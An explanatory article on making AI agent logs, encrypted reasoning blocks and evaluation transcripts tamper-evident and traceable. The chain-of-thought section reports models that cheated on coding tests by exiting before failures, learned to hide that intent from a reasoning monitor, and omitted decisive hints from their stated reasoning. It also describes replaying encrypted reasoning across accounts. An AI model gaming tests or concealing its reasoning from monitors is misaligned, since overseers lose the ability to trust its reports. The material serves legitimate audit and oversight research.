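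Suppose an agent is meant to send a contract to the company's lawyer but sends it to a newspaper instead. The minimum log entry could be the same for either recipient, apart from details such as the time. Even if a hash protected that entry from undetected changes, an auditor couldn't tell from it that anything had gone wrong. The security organization OWASP asks developers to log arguments such as the recipient, and operators can add them to the minimum entry.

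An email in Zhao and colleagues' invented case shows how the extra fields help. The agent's entry records the recipient, the attachment's hash and a grant. At 10:02:11, the authorization server recorded that a person had approved that grant for the same recipient and hash. Four seconds later, the mail gateway recorded the delivery, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. An auditor can compare all three records, but if the agent's entry had only the minimum fields, it would have no recipient or attachment hash to compare. Since an email address is personal data, the operator could log it as a salted digest and reveal the address only to the auditor.

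AIMS is stricter about approvals. A user's click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window doesn't authorize an action unless the system ties the click to a grant from the authorization server, but each operator decides which actions need a grant. Zhao and colleagues propose that future guidance bind every approval to the exact arguments it covers and name a second writer for each type of consequential action.

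### One agent that emails job applicants

A company might use an agent to screen job applications and email invitations or rejections. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the logging duties would apply to a new agent of this kind from December 2027. The rules on generated text already apply to its emails. The table compares what a hash-chained action log and a behavioral watermark, such as *TRACE*'s, would contribute.

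| Requirement | Hash-chained log | Behavioral watermark | What meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record relevant events (Article 12) | Yes, if it includes them | No | Automatic logging, with or without hashes |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Only if the company stores it that long | No | Storage and a retention policy |
| Tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision (Article 26(11)) | No | No | A notice to applicants |
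| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | No | No | A statement they can see |
| Mark generated text (Article 50(2)) | No | No | A mark in or attached to the email |
| Make audit records tamper-evident (AIMS) | Yes, with an outside checkpoint | No | A chain or signed log with a checkpoint |

The hash-chained log satisfies Article 12 because of what it records, and the chain adds nothing to legal compliance. A hash-chained log that recorded only the time of each email would probably fail, because it would do little to help the company identify risks. The chain matters for AIMS and for anyone who later doubts the company's account.

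The behavioral watermark meets none of the requirements. It is in the agent's choice of actions, such as whether it opens the résumé or the cover letter first, and an applicant who receives the rejection email never sees those choices. A watermark in the email's wording would reach the applicant, although a two-sentence rejection may be too short for reliable detection.

The behavioral mark would fit Article 50(2) poorly even if a published action log counted as generated text, as a developer might argue. A single log is often too short for detection, and the public doesn't have the secret key. The mark could help the developer prove in a private dispute that a reseller had used its agent, but these provisions don't require that kind of attribution.

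Suppose a rejected applicant complains that nobody reviewed the agent's decision. A hash-chained log can show that an entry recording an approval hasn't changed since the last checkpoint, but a grant from a separate authorization server would be better evidence that someone approved the rejection.

Even these records wouldn't show whether the approver read the application. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either. If one recruiter approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, the timestamps would support the applicant's case better than any of the hashes.

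## Chain-of-thought records

Timestamps can show that a recruiter approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, but not why the agent recommended them. The model's reasoning might explain that. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can log this reasoning in full. With the leading commercial models, it gets at most a summary, plus an encrypted copy that only the provider can read.

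### What providers return

Providers used to disclose more of their models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy. OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements, and *Gemini thinking* describes Google's.

| Provider | Readable text | Encrypted reasoning |
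|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary on request, with nothing by default on newer models | In every thinking block |
| OpenAI | A summary on request | In every reasoning item when OpenAI doesn't store the conversation |
| Google | A summary on request | In every thought step |

The encrypted copy exists because many conversations with a model aren't stored on the provider's server. The customer's software sends the whole history with each request, so the provider can have the customer store the reasoning too.

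Some Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. If a customer has turned on reasoning summaries, Anthropic returns these notes in the same kind of block as the summaries, with nothing to tell them apart. Someone reading the log could mistake a note to the user for the model's private reasoning.

### The round trip

If the coding agent runs on Claude, one step of its work goes like this:

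1. The harness sends the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools and the bug report.
2. The model reasons and asks to read a file. Anthropic's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it in a thinking block, together with the tool call.
3. The harness reads the file. It sends the whole conversation back with the block unchanged and the file's contents at the end.
4. The server checks and decrypts the block, then puts the reasoning back into the model's input. The model continues from there, and its next reply can include a new block.

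During a series of tool calls, the harness has to return these blocks complete. If it changes a single byte of the ciphertext, the server rejects the request, so the block is a fragile mark on the reasoning inside it.

The readable text beside the ciphertext is unprotected. If that text field starts out empty, Anthropic ignores anything the customer adds to it. An operator could write "the tests passed, so the fix is ready" there, and the server would still accept the block. The log would then show invented reasoning next to genuine ciphertext, and an outside reader couldn't tell that the two didn't match.

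An invalid-signature error doesn't prove tampering. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on 23 January in which the server returned these errors when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic fixed the fault for new requests within hours, but blocks that customers had received during an eight-hour period could still fail on a different platform, even if nobody had altered them.

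### A "signature" that only the provider can check

The cryptographer Matthew Green became curious about Anthropic's "signature" field after an error message mentioned a signature in a thinking block. In May 2026, his *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reported a weekend of tests on blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Green found no actual signature in Anthropic's blocks. Their length varied with the amount of reasoning, any change to the ciphertext caused an error, and the encrypted parts of one block didn't work in another. This behavior suggests authenticated encryption, which uses one secret key both to hide a message and to detect changes:

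(c, t) = Enc(K, n, R)

Here R is the reasoning, K is the provider's key and n is a number the provider should use only once with K. The result is a ciphertext c and a tag t, which works like a MAC. Decryption returns R if c, t and n are unchanged, and an error otherwise.

This is still an inference by outsiders. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) notes that no provider had described its mechanism in detail by July.

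If Green is right, only the provider can check a block, and it could also create a valid one at any time. A block would therefore be weak evidence in a dispute between the provider and its customer. With a real signature over the ciphertext, outsiders could confirm that the provider had issued the block, even though they couldn't read it.

### Genuine reasoning in the wrong conversation

The servers also accepted unmodified blocks that Green replayed in other sessions and accounts, and OpenAI's servers accepted them across models. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When Green replayed the block in a new session under a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it.

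Most replays didn't visibly change the model's answer, so the server accepting a replay didn't show that the model had used the reasoning. It did suggest that each provider used a single key for all its customers. OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the findings, although Green's test scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might warn developers in its documentation. In August, researchers who had read Green's post reported a working attack in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

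Replays matter for audits because a genuine block can still give a false account of a run. The coding agent submitted its fix without rerunning the tests. Its operator could replace the block before that submission with one from another run, in which the model correctly reasoned that all the tests had passed. Every byte of the replacement block would be authentic, and the server would accept it. Holliman and Memon exploited the same weakness to make counterfeit images.

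To prevent this, the tag has to cover the context as well as the content. Many authenticated encryption schemes allow this through associated data, which the tag protects but the encryption doesn't hide:

(c, t) = Enc(K, n, R, A)

If A contains the account, the model and a hash of the conversation so far, the block decrypts only when all three match. The provider doesn't need to store A because its server can recompute it from each request.

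### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic has since introduced a check on context, though it hasn't published the cryptography behind it. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that a thinking block is now tied to the system prompt, the tools and every message before it, and that the request can fail if any of these changes. Only certain models can read a given block, and blocks from some models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

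The rules began with new accounts on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's support article on the change gives this coverage:

| Claude model | Conversation check for accounts created from 31 August | Conversation check for older accounts | Block tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

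Anthropic says it wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. It says distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts and often alter the earlier turns of a conversation to extract the hidden reasoning. It started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. Tying blocks to accounts also helps keep private information in the reasoning from leaking when someone shares a transcript.

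The check can expose edits to an agent's history, although Anthropic didn't design it for audits. If the coding agent reasons before each of its five actions, its fourth reasoning block comes just after the failed test. Changing "failed" to "passed" then invalidates blocks 4 and 5 but not blocks 1 to 3, which shows that the edit is between blocks 3 and 4.

But only Anthropic's server can perform this check, and it doesn't cover anything after the last block. With models that tie blocks to accounts, an auditor would have to use the operator's account or a linked one. If the auditor sent the conversation from any other account, the server would drop the blocks without an error and the model would answer without them. The check also can't detect false information that the harness gave the model during the run, because the block is tied to whatever the model received.

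### What the binding costs

It is often reasonable for a harness to edit earlier messages, for example to compact them. Some harnesses also insert reminders into the history or change the available tools partway through a task. With preserved thinking, any of these edits can invalidate the later blocks.

Anthropic expects compaction by the customer's own software to be the most common problem. It offers a beta replacement that runs on its servers and can keep the latest turns word for word. Another beta feature lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. Developers can also have the server drop invalid blocks instead of returning an error, but the model then loses that reasoning and may produce much more output, which costs more. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, advises developers to keep their harnesses append-only, and an audit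 trail should be append-only too.

Removing secrets is more disruptive. If an access token appears at step 2 and the operator removes it from the history, Anthropic tells the operator to remove every later thinking block too. The context check would reject those blocks anyway, but deleting them also protects privacy, because the model may have repeated the token in its reasoning and the operator can't search the ciphertext to find out. Salted digests, which let an operator hide one field of an ordinary log entry, can't remove one sentence from a block that the operator can't read.

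### OpenAI's and Google's checks

OpenAI introduced a similar context check with GPT-6.2. When a reasoning item fails the check, the server drops it and gives the reason in its response. But OpenAI defines a changed history more narrowly than Anthropic does, as the table shows.

| Change before the conversation is resent | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites an earlier tool result | Error, or later blocks dropped if the developer chooses | Later reasoning dropped |
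| Someone deletes a whole earlier message or item | Error, or later blocks dropped if the developer chooses | No effect by itself |
| The harness adds new steps at the end | No effect | No effect |
| An unlinked account or another organization sends it | Blocks dropped | Reasoning dropped |

With GPT-6.2, changing "failed" to "passed" would therefore invalidate the later reasoning, but deleting the failed test run might not. This makes sense for a company trying to prevent distillation while letting customers shorten long conversations. But an auditor also needs to detect deletions, which are one of the most important kinds of tampering.

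OpenAI also checks an optional identifier for the end user. If a customer supplies one identifier when the model produces the reasoning and a different one when sending it back, the server drops the reasoning. The server also drops it if the customer switches to another model family or to a less capable model.

OpenAI's *Compaction* describes how the company's servers can condense a long conversation into an encrypted item that carries forward earlier information and reasoning. The harness can then drop the older messages from later requests. If it also deletes them from its log, an auditor will find a ciphertext instead of a record of the agent's earlier actions.

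The checks described in Google's *Thought signatures* are mainly for whether a signature is present and in the right position. When a Gemini 3 model calls a tool, the harness has to return the signature in the same part of the message where it arrived. The server returns an error if a required signature is missing from the current turn, but it doesn't validate earlier turns.

Google also documents a placeholder that skips validation for tool calls Gemini didn't make, such as those in a history from another company's model. Google strongly discourages its use, but it lets a conversation containing such calls pass the server's checks. An auditor who relies on the signatures should look for placeholders first.

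### What an outside auditor can learn from the reasoning

Even with a valid block in the right conversation, an auditor can't compare the summary with the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't test this. If the raw reasoning included "I should rerun the tests, but I'll skip them" and the summary mentioned only the edit, every cryptographic check would still pass.

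The harness can't reliably get around this by asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer. Several recent Claude models may refuse, and a model that complied would be writing a new account of its reasoning, which would itself need to be compared with the original.

A provider could make later comparison possible by signing the summary together with a salted hash of the raw reasoning:

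s = Sign(private key, summary, H(salt, R))

If a court later ordered the provider to disclose R and the salt, anyone could check that the provider hadn't replaced the reasoning since signing. An expert could then judge whether the summary was fair. Until then, the signature would show only that the provider had committed to the reasoning and the summary.

The raw reasoning may not give the model's real reasons either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are old, and the questions were simpler than an agent's work, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But the experiment shows that a model can write plausible reasoning that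 leaves out something that influenced its answer.

No mark can reveal such an omission, because the marked text is the same whether or not it describes what drove the decision. To test for one, researchers have to change the model's input and see whether both the answer and the reasoning change, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Marks that survive distillation

Encryption is meant to keep a competitor from copying the reasoning. If a competitor gets readable reasoning anyway, from an open-weight model or a leak, a robust mark might help the owner show that someone trained another model on it.

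The green-and-red watermarks for text can work this way. A student model trained on marked text learns to favor the green words slightly, even though its developer never had the key. The owner can then have the student write new text and count the green words. If half of all words are green by chance and G of the T words in the sample are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If 52% of the student's words are green, z is only 0.8 in a sample of 400 words, which could easily happen by chance. In 10,000 words it reaches 4, which an unmarked model would reach about once in 30,000 tests. The owner has to count each repeated phrase only once, because otherwise a model that often repeats the same green phrase could raise a false alarm.

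Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the mark even when only 5% of the student's training text carried it. A result this strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

But a student's developer can remove the inherited mark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this either by paraphrasing the training text with the watermark in mind or by adjusting the student's word probabilities as it generated text. Both methods eliminated the mark, and the second also let the student keep what it had learned from the original model. The mark is therefore useful mainly against a developer who doesn't suspect it is there or doesn't bother to remove it.

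Neither study focused on hidden reasoning, which adds another difficulty. A mark in the word choices of the raw reasoning is unlikely to survive in a summary, because a different model chooses the summary's words. The provider would have to mark the summaries to catch someone who trains on them.

This kind of mark also answers a different question from an auditor's. It can suggest that a student model learned from the owner's text. It can't show that a particular reasoning record belongs to a particular run, or that nobody has edited it. (Marks in agents' recorded actions can likewise pass to models trained on them.)

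### Whether to keep reasoning in an audit log

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly to protect privacy, and the new encrypted blocks strengthen their case. An operator that logs these blocks stores text that it can't read, search or redact, and that may contain customers' personal data. Summaries are readable, but someone who reads one in a dispute may give it too much weight.

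The main argument for keeping reasoning is that actions often don't reveal intent. The coding agent's log shows that it submitted the second edit without rerunning the tests, but not whether the model overlooked them or decided to skip them because it expected another failure. An engineer would fix these problems differently. Google recommends reading summaries of the reasoning to understand failures, even though they give only an indirect view of it.

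There is also evidence that raw reasoning helps catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. A second model caught 60% of the systematic cheating when it monitored only the actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

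The same study found that training the model to avoid suspicious reasoning taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. A log of innocent reasoning is therefore weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

These findings support keeping reasoning records as leads for investigators, but not as proof of what an agent did or why. The 95% figure also comes from researchers who could read the raw text, which customers of commercial models can't. The case for logging is strongest for companies that run open-weight models and for the providers of commercial ones.

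Other companies can store the summaries and encrypted blocks separately from the action log, with stricter access and a shorter retention period. The harness can put a salted digest of each summary and block in the log's hash chain, next to the action it preceded, so that the operator can later erase a summary without breaking the chain. The harness should label the readable text as a summary and record which model produced the reasoning.

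The digest also ties each block to its place in the run without relying on the provider's checks. If someone swaps in a genuine block from another run after an outside party has stored a checkpoint, the block will not match the digest. An auditor can detect the swap even if they can't read either block.

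## Evaluation transcripts

An evaluation transcript usually contains an action log and some reasoning, so the marks for those records can protect it too. But a published score summarizes many runs, and the developer that publishes it often decides which runs to count. A reader may therefore ask whether someone edited a transcript or left out bad runs. People may also disagree about which model produced a transcript, who leaked a confidential copy, or whether another company trained a model on the transcript.

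### Edited transcripts and missing runs

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent 100 times to find out how often it deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The agent does this in 12 runs. The developer leaves out 10 of those transcripts and publishes the other 90, so the apparent rate falls from 12% to 2.2%. A signature on each of the 90 transcripts will still verify, because nobody has edited them.

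To make the gap visible, the developer has to register two hashes with an outside party, such as a witnessed transparency log:

1. Before the first run, it registers the hash of a plan that names the model version, tasks, settings, scoring rule and number of runs.
2. After the last run and before scoring, it registers the root of a Merkle tree with one leaf for each planned run. A run that crashed still gets a leaf, containing whatever the harness recorded.

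A reader with the plan and the 90 transcripts can then confirm that each transcript is in the tree and that ten are missing. The missing runs could all be good or all be bad, so the true rate is between 2% and 12%. Sometimes a developer has a legitimate reason to withhold a transcript, for example if it contains a working cyberattack. If each leaf covers the score and the text separately, the developer can reveal all 100 scores and withhold only the ten texts.

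The second hash may come too late if someone watches the runs as they finish. That person can usually recognize a bad outcome without an official score and could replace that run before the developer builds the tree. Registering the start of every run with the outside party would expose the replacement.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, charges every audit that starts against a fixed error budget, even if the audit never finishes. Without such a budget, ten attempts at a test with a 5% chance of a false success would produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. If the ten attempts split the 5% equally, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of a false success, and the overall chance stays at or below 5%.

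The plan can also cover less obvious choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers fix the exact prompts in advance and disclose their pilot tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, covers whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results.

Once the transcripts are fixed, anyone who has them can repeat the scoring. Zhao and colleagues reran a small benchmark of rules that flag agents with too many permissions, and reproduced the output byte for byte. This was easy because the process involved no language model. But a reproducible score can mean little. One rule scored 0.654 out of 1, while flagging every agent scored 0.601.

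Registration can't rule out secret runs. If the true rate of bad runs is 12%, a developer that secretly runs the whole set ten times and picks the best result would report about 7 in 100 on average. An outside party can make earlier runs useless by choosing the tasks or random seeds after the developer registers the plan, but the developer could still invent transcripts. *MemStrata* (2026), which reports tests of a memory system for language models, acknowledges that hashes and full accounting don't prevent fabricated runs or selection outside the harness.

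*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for agent evaluations. Reports in this format are currently unsigned, so anyone who handles one could edit it, but hashes and signatures are planned.

### Fingerprints of a model's computation

A developer could also test a more cautious model and publish the transcripts under the name of the one it sells. A signature would show who vouched for the transcripts, but not which model wrote them.

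An auditor who has the named model's weights can run the model again but may get different text. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five open-weight models. Even at 0.3%, a 1,000-token answer has only about a 5% chance of coming out identical, so comparing hashes would reject most genuine transcripts.

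*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a semi-fragile mark that tolerates rounding differences but fails if the model or prompt changes. For each token, a model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding disturbs small numbers the most, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest and their positions, once every 32 tokens. This fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full hidden states of 32 tokens.

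To check a transcript, the auditor has the named model read it and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint. Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process all the tokens at once. Computers store each number as a power of two multiplied by a fraction. TOPLOC rejects the transcript if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the fractions differ too much where the powers match.

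| What differed between writing and checking | Powers that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software for part of the computation | At most 28 |
| A short instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the researchers set its thresholds after analyzing the error statistics, so errors could appear on new hardware. They also warn that small changes to a prompt are harder to detect and that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model look similar.

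TOPLOC is already in practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project in which untrusted computers generated text for rewards and validators checked it with TOPLOC. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and validators could check random samples instead of every output because contributors didn't know which ones would be checked.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, improved the detection of quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money. Their Activation-DiFR compresses the whole hidden state instead of keeping the largest entries. It detected 4-bit quantization from just two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

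Both fingerprints have a serious weakness as evidence about transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone can write any text, have the named model read it, and obtain a perfect fingerprint. A developer could change "I'll delete the failing test" to "I'll fix the bug" and compute a matching fingerprint. Registering the original fingerprint before scoring would expose a later edit, but not text that another model wrote from the start.

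Token-DiFR, their other method, checks how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible token a score ℓ. The software adds random noise g, multiplied by a temperature setting T, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can regenerate the noise. If c is the token in the transcript and v is the auditor's own choice, the auditor computes

gap = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

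The gap is zero when the tokens match, and more than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Many large gaps suggest that the run used a different model or different settings. The plan should set the seeds in advance, because a developer who chose them later could try many and keep the runs it liked.

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model run on a mix of GPUs, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Because it averages over many tokens, it is also a poor test for a single altered word.

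These methods require the model's weights and the complete prompt, and Token-DiFR also needs the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers of closed models have none of this. For these models, the provider has to run the check itself or give an auditor access.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests hosted models using summaries that the provider releases. The method detected quantized versions of three models with AUCs mostly above 0.96. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught only 4% to 45% of 8-bit substitutions for the smallest model, depending on the type of text.

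### Exact reruns and attested hardware

An ordinary hash works if the auditor can reproduce the computation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs gave bit-identical results when they used the same type of GPU, weights, division of the model across GPUs, software versions and batch size. Only the batch size normally changes during a run, and recording it takes one number per step. To reproduce the text, the auditor also needs the seed and sampling settings.

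The auditor may not need the same GPUs, since Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the intermediate results of a small model's main components bit for bit. The main exceptions, where reruns did not match exactly, were some models with weights stored as integers, including Kimi K2 Thinking, because their software adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

To rerun an agent, the auditor feeds the recorded tool results back to the model instead of calling the tools again. Checking a sample is often enough. If a developer used another model in 10 of its 100 runs, an auditor who reran 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 10. This works only if the developer fixed all 100 transcripts before learning which 20 the auditor would choose.

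Attested hardware can keep both the weights and the test questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. After running the test, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test code and data to the result, then publishes the statement in a transparency log.

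Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. It was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

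The statement covers only the combined result, so an enclave would also have to sign the root of the transcript tree to protect individual transcripts. A developer could shut down an enclave before it published a bad result, so registering every run is necessary here too.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove facts about a computation without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a hardware maker. Song's system took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. By default, it can accept a response in which just under half of the computation is wrong or just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. It could therefore detect a provider using a cheaper model throughout, but not changes to a few crucial words.

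| Check | What the verifier needs | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, fingerprints | Text from elsewhere that the named model has read |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, seed | A few altered words, or small changes in settings |
| Exact rerun | Weights, full prompt, seed, hardware and software details | Runs the developer never registered |
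| Attested hardware | The enclave's signed statement and trust in its maker | Flaws in the hardware, or runs the developer stopped |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the provider's published commitment | Changes below the permitted share |

### Tracing a leaked copy

Developers sometimes share confidential transcripts with regulators or outside testers. If one appears online, a hash can confirm that it is genuine but can't show who leaked it, because every recipient had the same file. Forensic watermarking, also known as traitor tracing, gives each recipient a slightly different copy. Six places in the transcript, each with two possible forms, give 64 combinations, which is enough for 50 recipients.

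This simple labeling fails if recipients compare their copies. Suppose Alice's label is 01, Bob's is 10 and Carol's is 11. Alice and Bob can see that their copies differ in both places, choose the "1" version each time, and publish a copy that points to Carol. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw described this kind of attack and designed codes that let the owner trace a mixed copy to at least one of the colluders, with a small chance of error.

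The codes rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can find and change a mark only where their copies differ (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011, *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*). So if all their copies have a 1 at a position, the leaked copy must have a 1 there too.

In 2003, Gábor Tardos used this idea in a much shorter code. For each place, the owner secretly picks a probability p and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. After a leak, the owner scores every recipient and accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold. In an improved version of the scoring, if p is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, recipients who also have a 1 gain √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points, and the others lose √(0.1/0.9), or about 0.33. An innocent recipient's gains and losses average to zero, while the colluders' scores tend to rise.

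The required number of places is

length = K · c² · ln(n/ε)

where c is the largest number of colluders the code must resist, n is the number of recipients, and ε is the permitted chance of accusing anyone innocent. Tardos proved that K = 100 is enough, and Laarhoven and de Weger reduced it to 23.79. The table gives the approximate lengths for 50 recipients and a 0.1% chance of a false accusation.

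| Colluders | Places needed, Tardos | Places needed, Laarhoven and de Weger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,328 | 1,030 |
| 3 | 9,738 | 2,317 |
| 5 | 27,049 | 6,435 |

For very large groups of colluders, K falls to about 4.93, but that proof doesn't apply to groups as small as these.

Few parts of a transcript can safely vary. The owner can change the spacing, the order of JSON fields or the wording of the harness's status messages, but changing the model's words, the tool results or the scores would damage the evidence. The coding-agent logs in Zeng and colleagues' study averaged about 41 actions, so a code that resists two colluders would need about 25 harmless variations per action.

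The code could fit if it were spread across a whole evaluation. A hundred logs of that length have about 4,100 actions, so one variation for every four actions would be enough. But a single leaked transcript would contain only about 1% of the code.

The marking assumption is also doubtful for text. Converting a JSON file to canonical form removes every mark in its spacing and field order, even if the leaker has only one copy. Rewording the status messages removes the remaining marks. Forensic marks in transcripts are therefore most likely to identify a careless leaker who acts alone.

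### Keeping marked copies verifiable

Forensic marks conflict with the commitment to the runs because each marked copy has a different hash, and none matches the hash in the tree. The developer can resolve this by committing to the unmarked original and signing each copy separately. The signature should cover the copy, its run number and the registered root.

A recipient can then confirm that the developer issued the copy as a version of run 37, for example, but not that it agrees with the original. If the recipient and developer dispute this, a neutral auditor can compare the two texts and check that they differ only in the permitted places. Hashing each entry separately reduces the need for an auditor. If the model's words, tool results and scores are the same in every copy, recipients can check those entries against the original commitment themselves.

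The marked entries need a secret salt in their hashes. Without the salt, recipients who knew of 20 places with two possible versions each could try the 1,048,576 combinations until one matched the original's hash, which would give them an unmarked copy to leak.

### Transcripts in training data

A model trained on an evaluation's transcripts may score well on it because it has seen the answers. To help developers avoid this, publishers can put a canary string, a long random identifier, in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. *Evaluation Cards* includes canaries among the details evaluators should report.

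The publisher can also ask a model to complete the string. Since guessing it is practically impossible, a correct answer shows that the model has encountered the string, though perhaps on a web page that quoted it and not in the transcripts. A wrong answer shows little, because models don't memorize all their training data. Anyone who wants to hide their use of the transcripts can delete the string with a single search-and-replace, so canaries mainly help developers who want to follow the rules. They don't interfere with the commitment, because the publisher can add the same string to every transcript before hashing.

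*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, February 2026) introduces ActHook, which is harder to remove. In the paper's coding example, the publisher selects 5% of the logs and adds the secret phrase "It is a thorny Issue." to the user's request in each. A language model then writes an extra action for each of these logs, such as listing the directory after the agent creates a file. A model trained on the logs learns to take the extra action more often when the phrase is in the request.

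To test a suspect model, the publisher gives it tasks with and without the phrase and compares how often the extra action appears. If these rates are q_k and q_c, the number of trials needed is

n ≥ (z_a·√(q_c(1 − q_c)) + z_b·√(q_k(1 − q_k)))² / (q_k − q_c)²

where z_a and z_b depend on the permitted rates of false alarms and misses. For 1% false alarms and 5% misses, they are 2.33 and 1.645. If the phrase raises the rate from 10% to 50%, 15 trials are enough. If it raises the rate only to 20%, the publisher needs 185.

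Meng and colleagues tested two kinds of extra action on a model with 7 billion parameters. Standalone actions, such as printing the current directory, can go anywhere in a log. Contextual actions follow a particular event, such as creating a file. The average AUC was 0.943, compared with 0.555 for an older watermark for code. The researchers also instructed a language model to paraphrase the marked logs and remove any watermark before training.

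| Training data | Standalone: AUC before and after paraphrasing | Contextual: AUC before and after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.995, 0.998 | 0.963, 0.915 |
| Web search | 0.996, 0.997 | 0.879, 0.831 |
| Coding | 0.883, 0.945 | 0.942, 0.560 |

The standalone mark survived in all three cases, but paraphrasing reduced detection of the contextual mark in coding logs almost to chance. The paper's introduction reports AUCs above 0.85 after such attacks, but two of these six results are not that high. Detection also depended on model size. A 3-billion-parameter model barely learned the mark from coding logs, with AUCs of about 0.52 to 0.59.

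The mark had little effect on performance. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.0% of coding tasks after training on unmarked logs, and 12.3% or 12.7% after training on marked ones.

ActHook suits large training sets better than a single evaluation. Its experiments used 50 to 100 marked logs per dataset, and the paper cites evidence that the number of marked examples matters more than their share. Marking 5% of a 100-run evaluation would give only five marked logs. The publisher could mark all 100, but that would make the repeated phrase easier to notice.

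ActHook also adds actions the agent never took, so the log is no longer an accurate record of the run. For the mathematics and web-search logs, a language model invented the results of those actions. A publisher that uses ActHook should first commit to the original transcripts, then keep them available to auditors and label the released files as altered copies. On the label, the publisher can disclose that the files contain added actions without identifying them or revealing the phrase.
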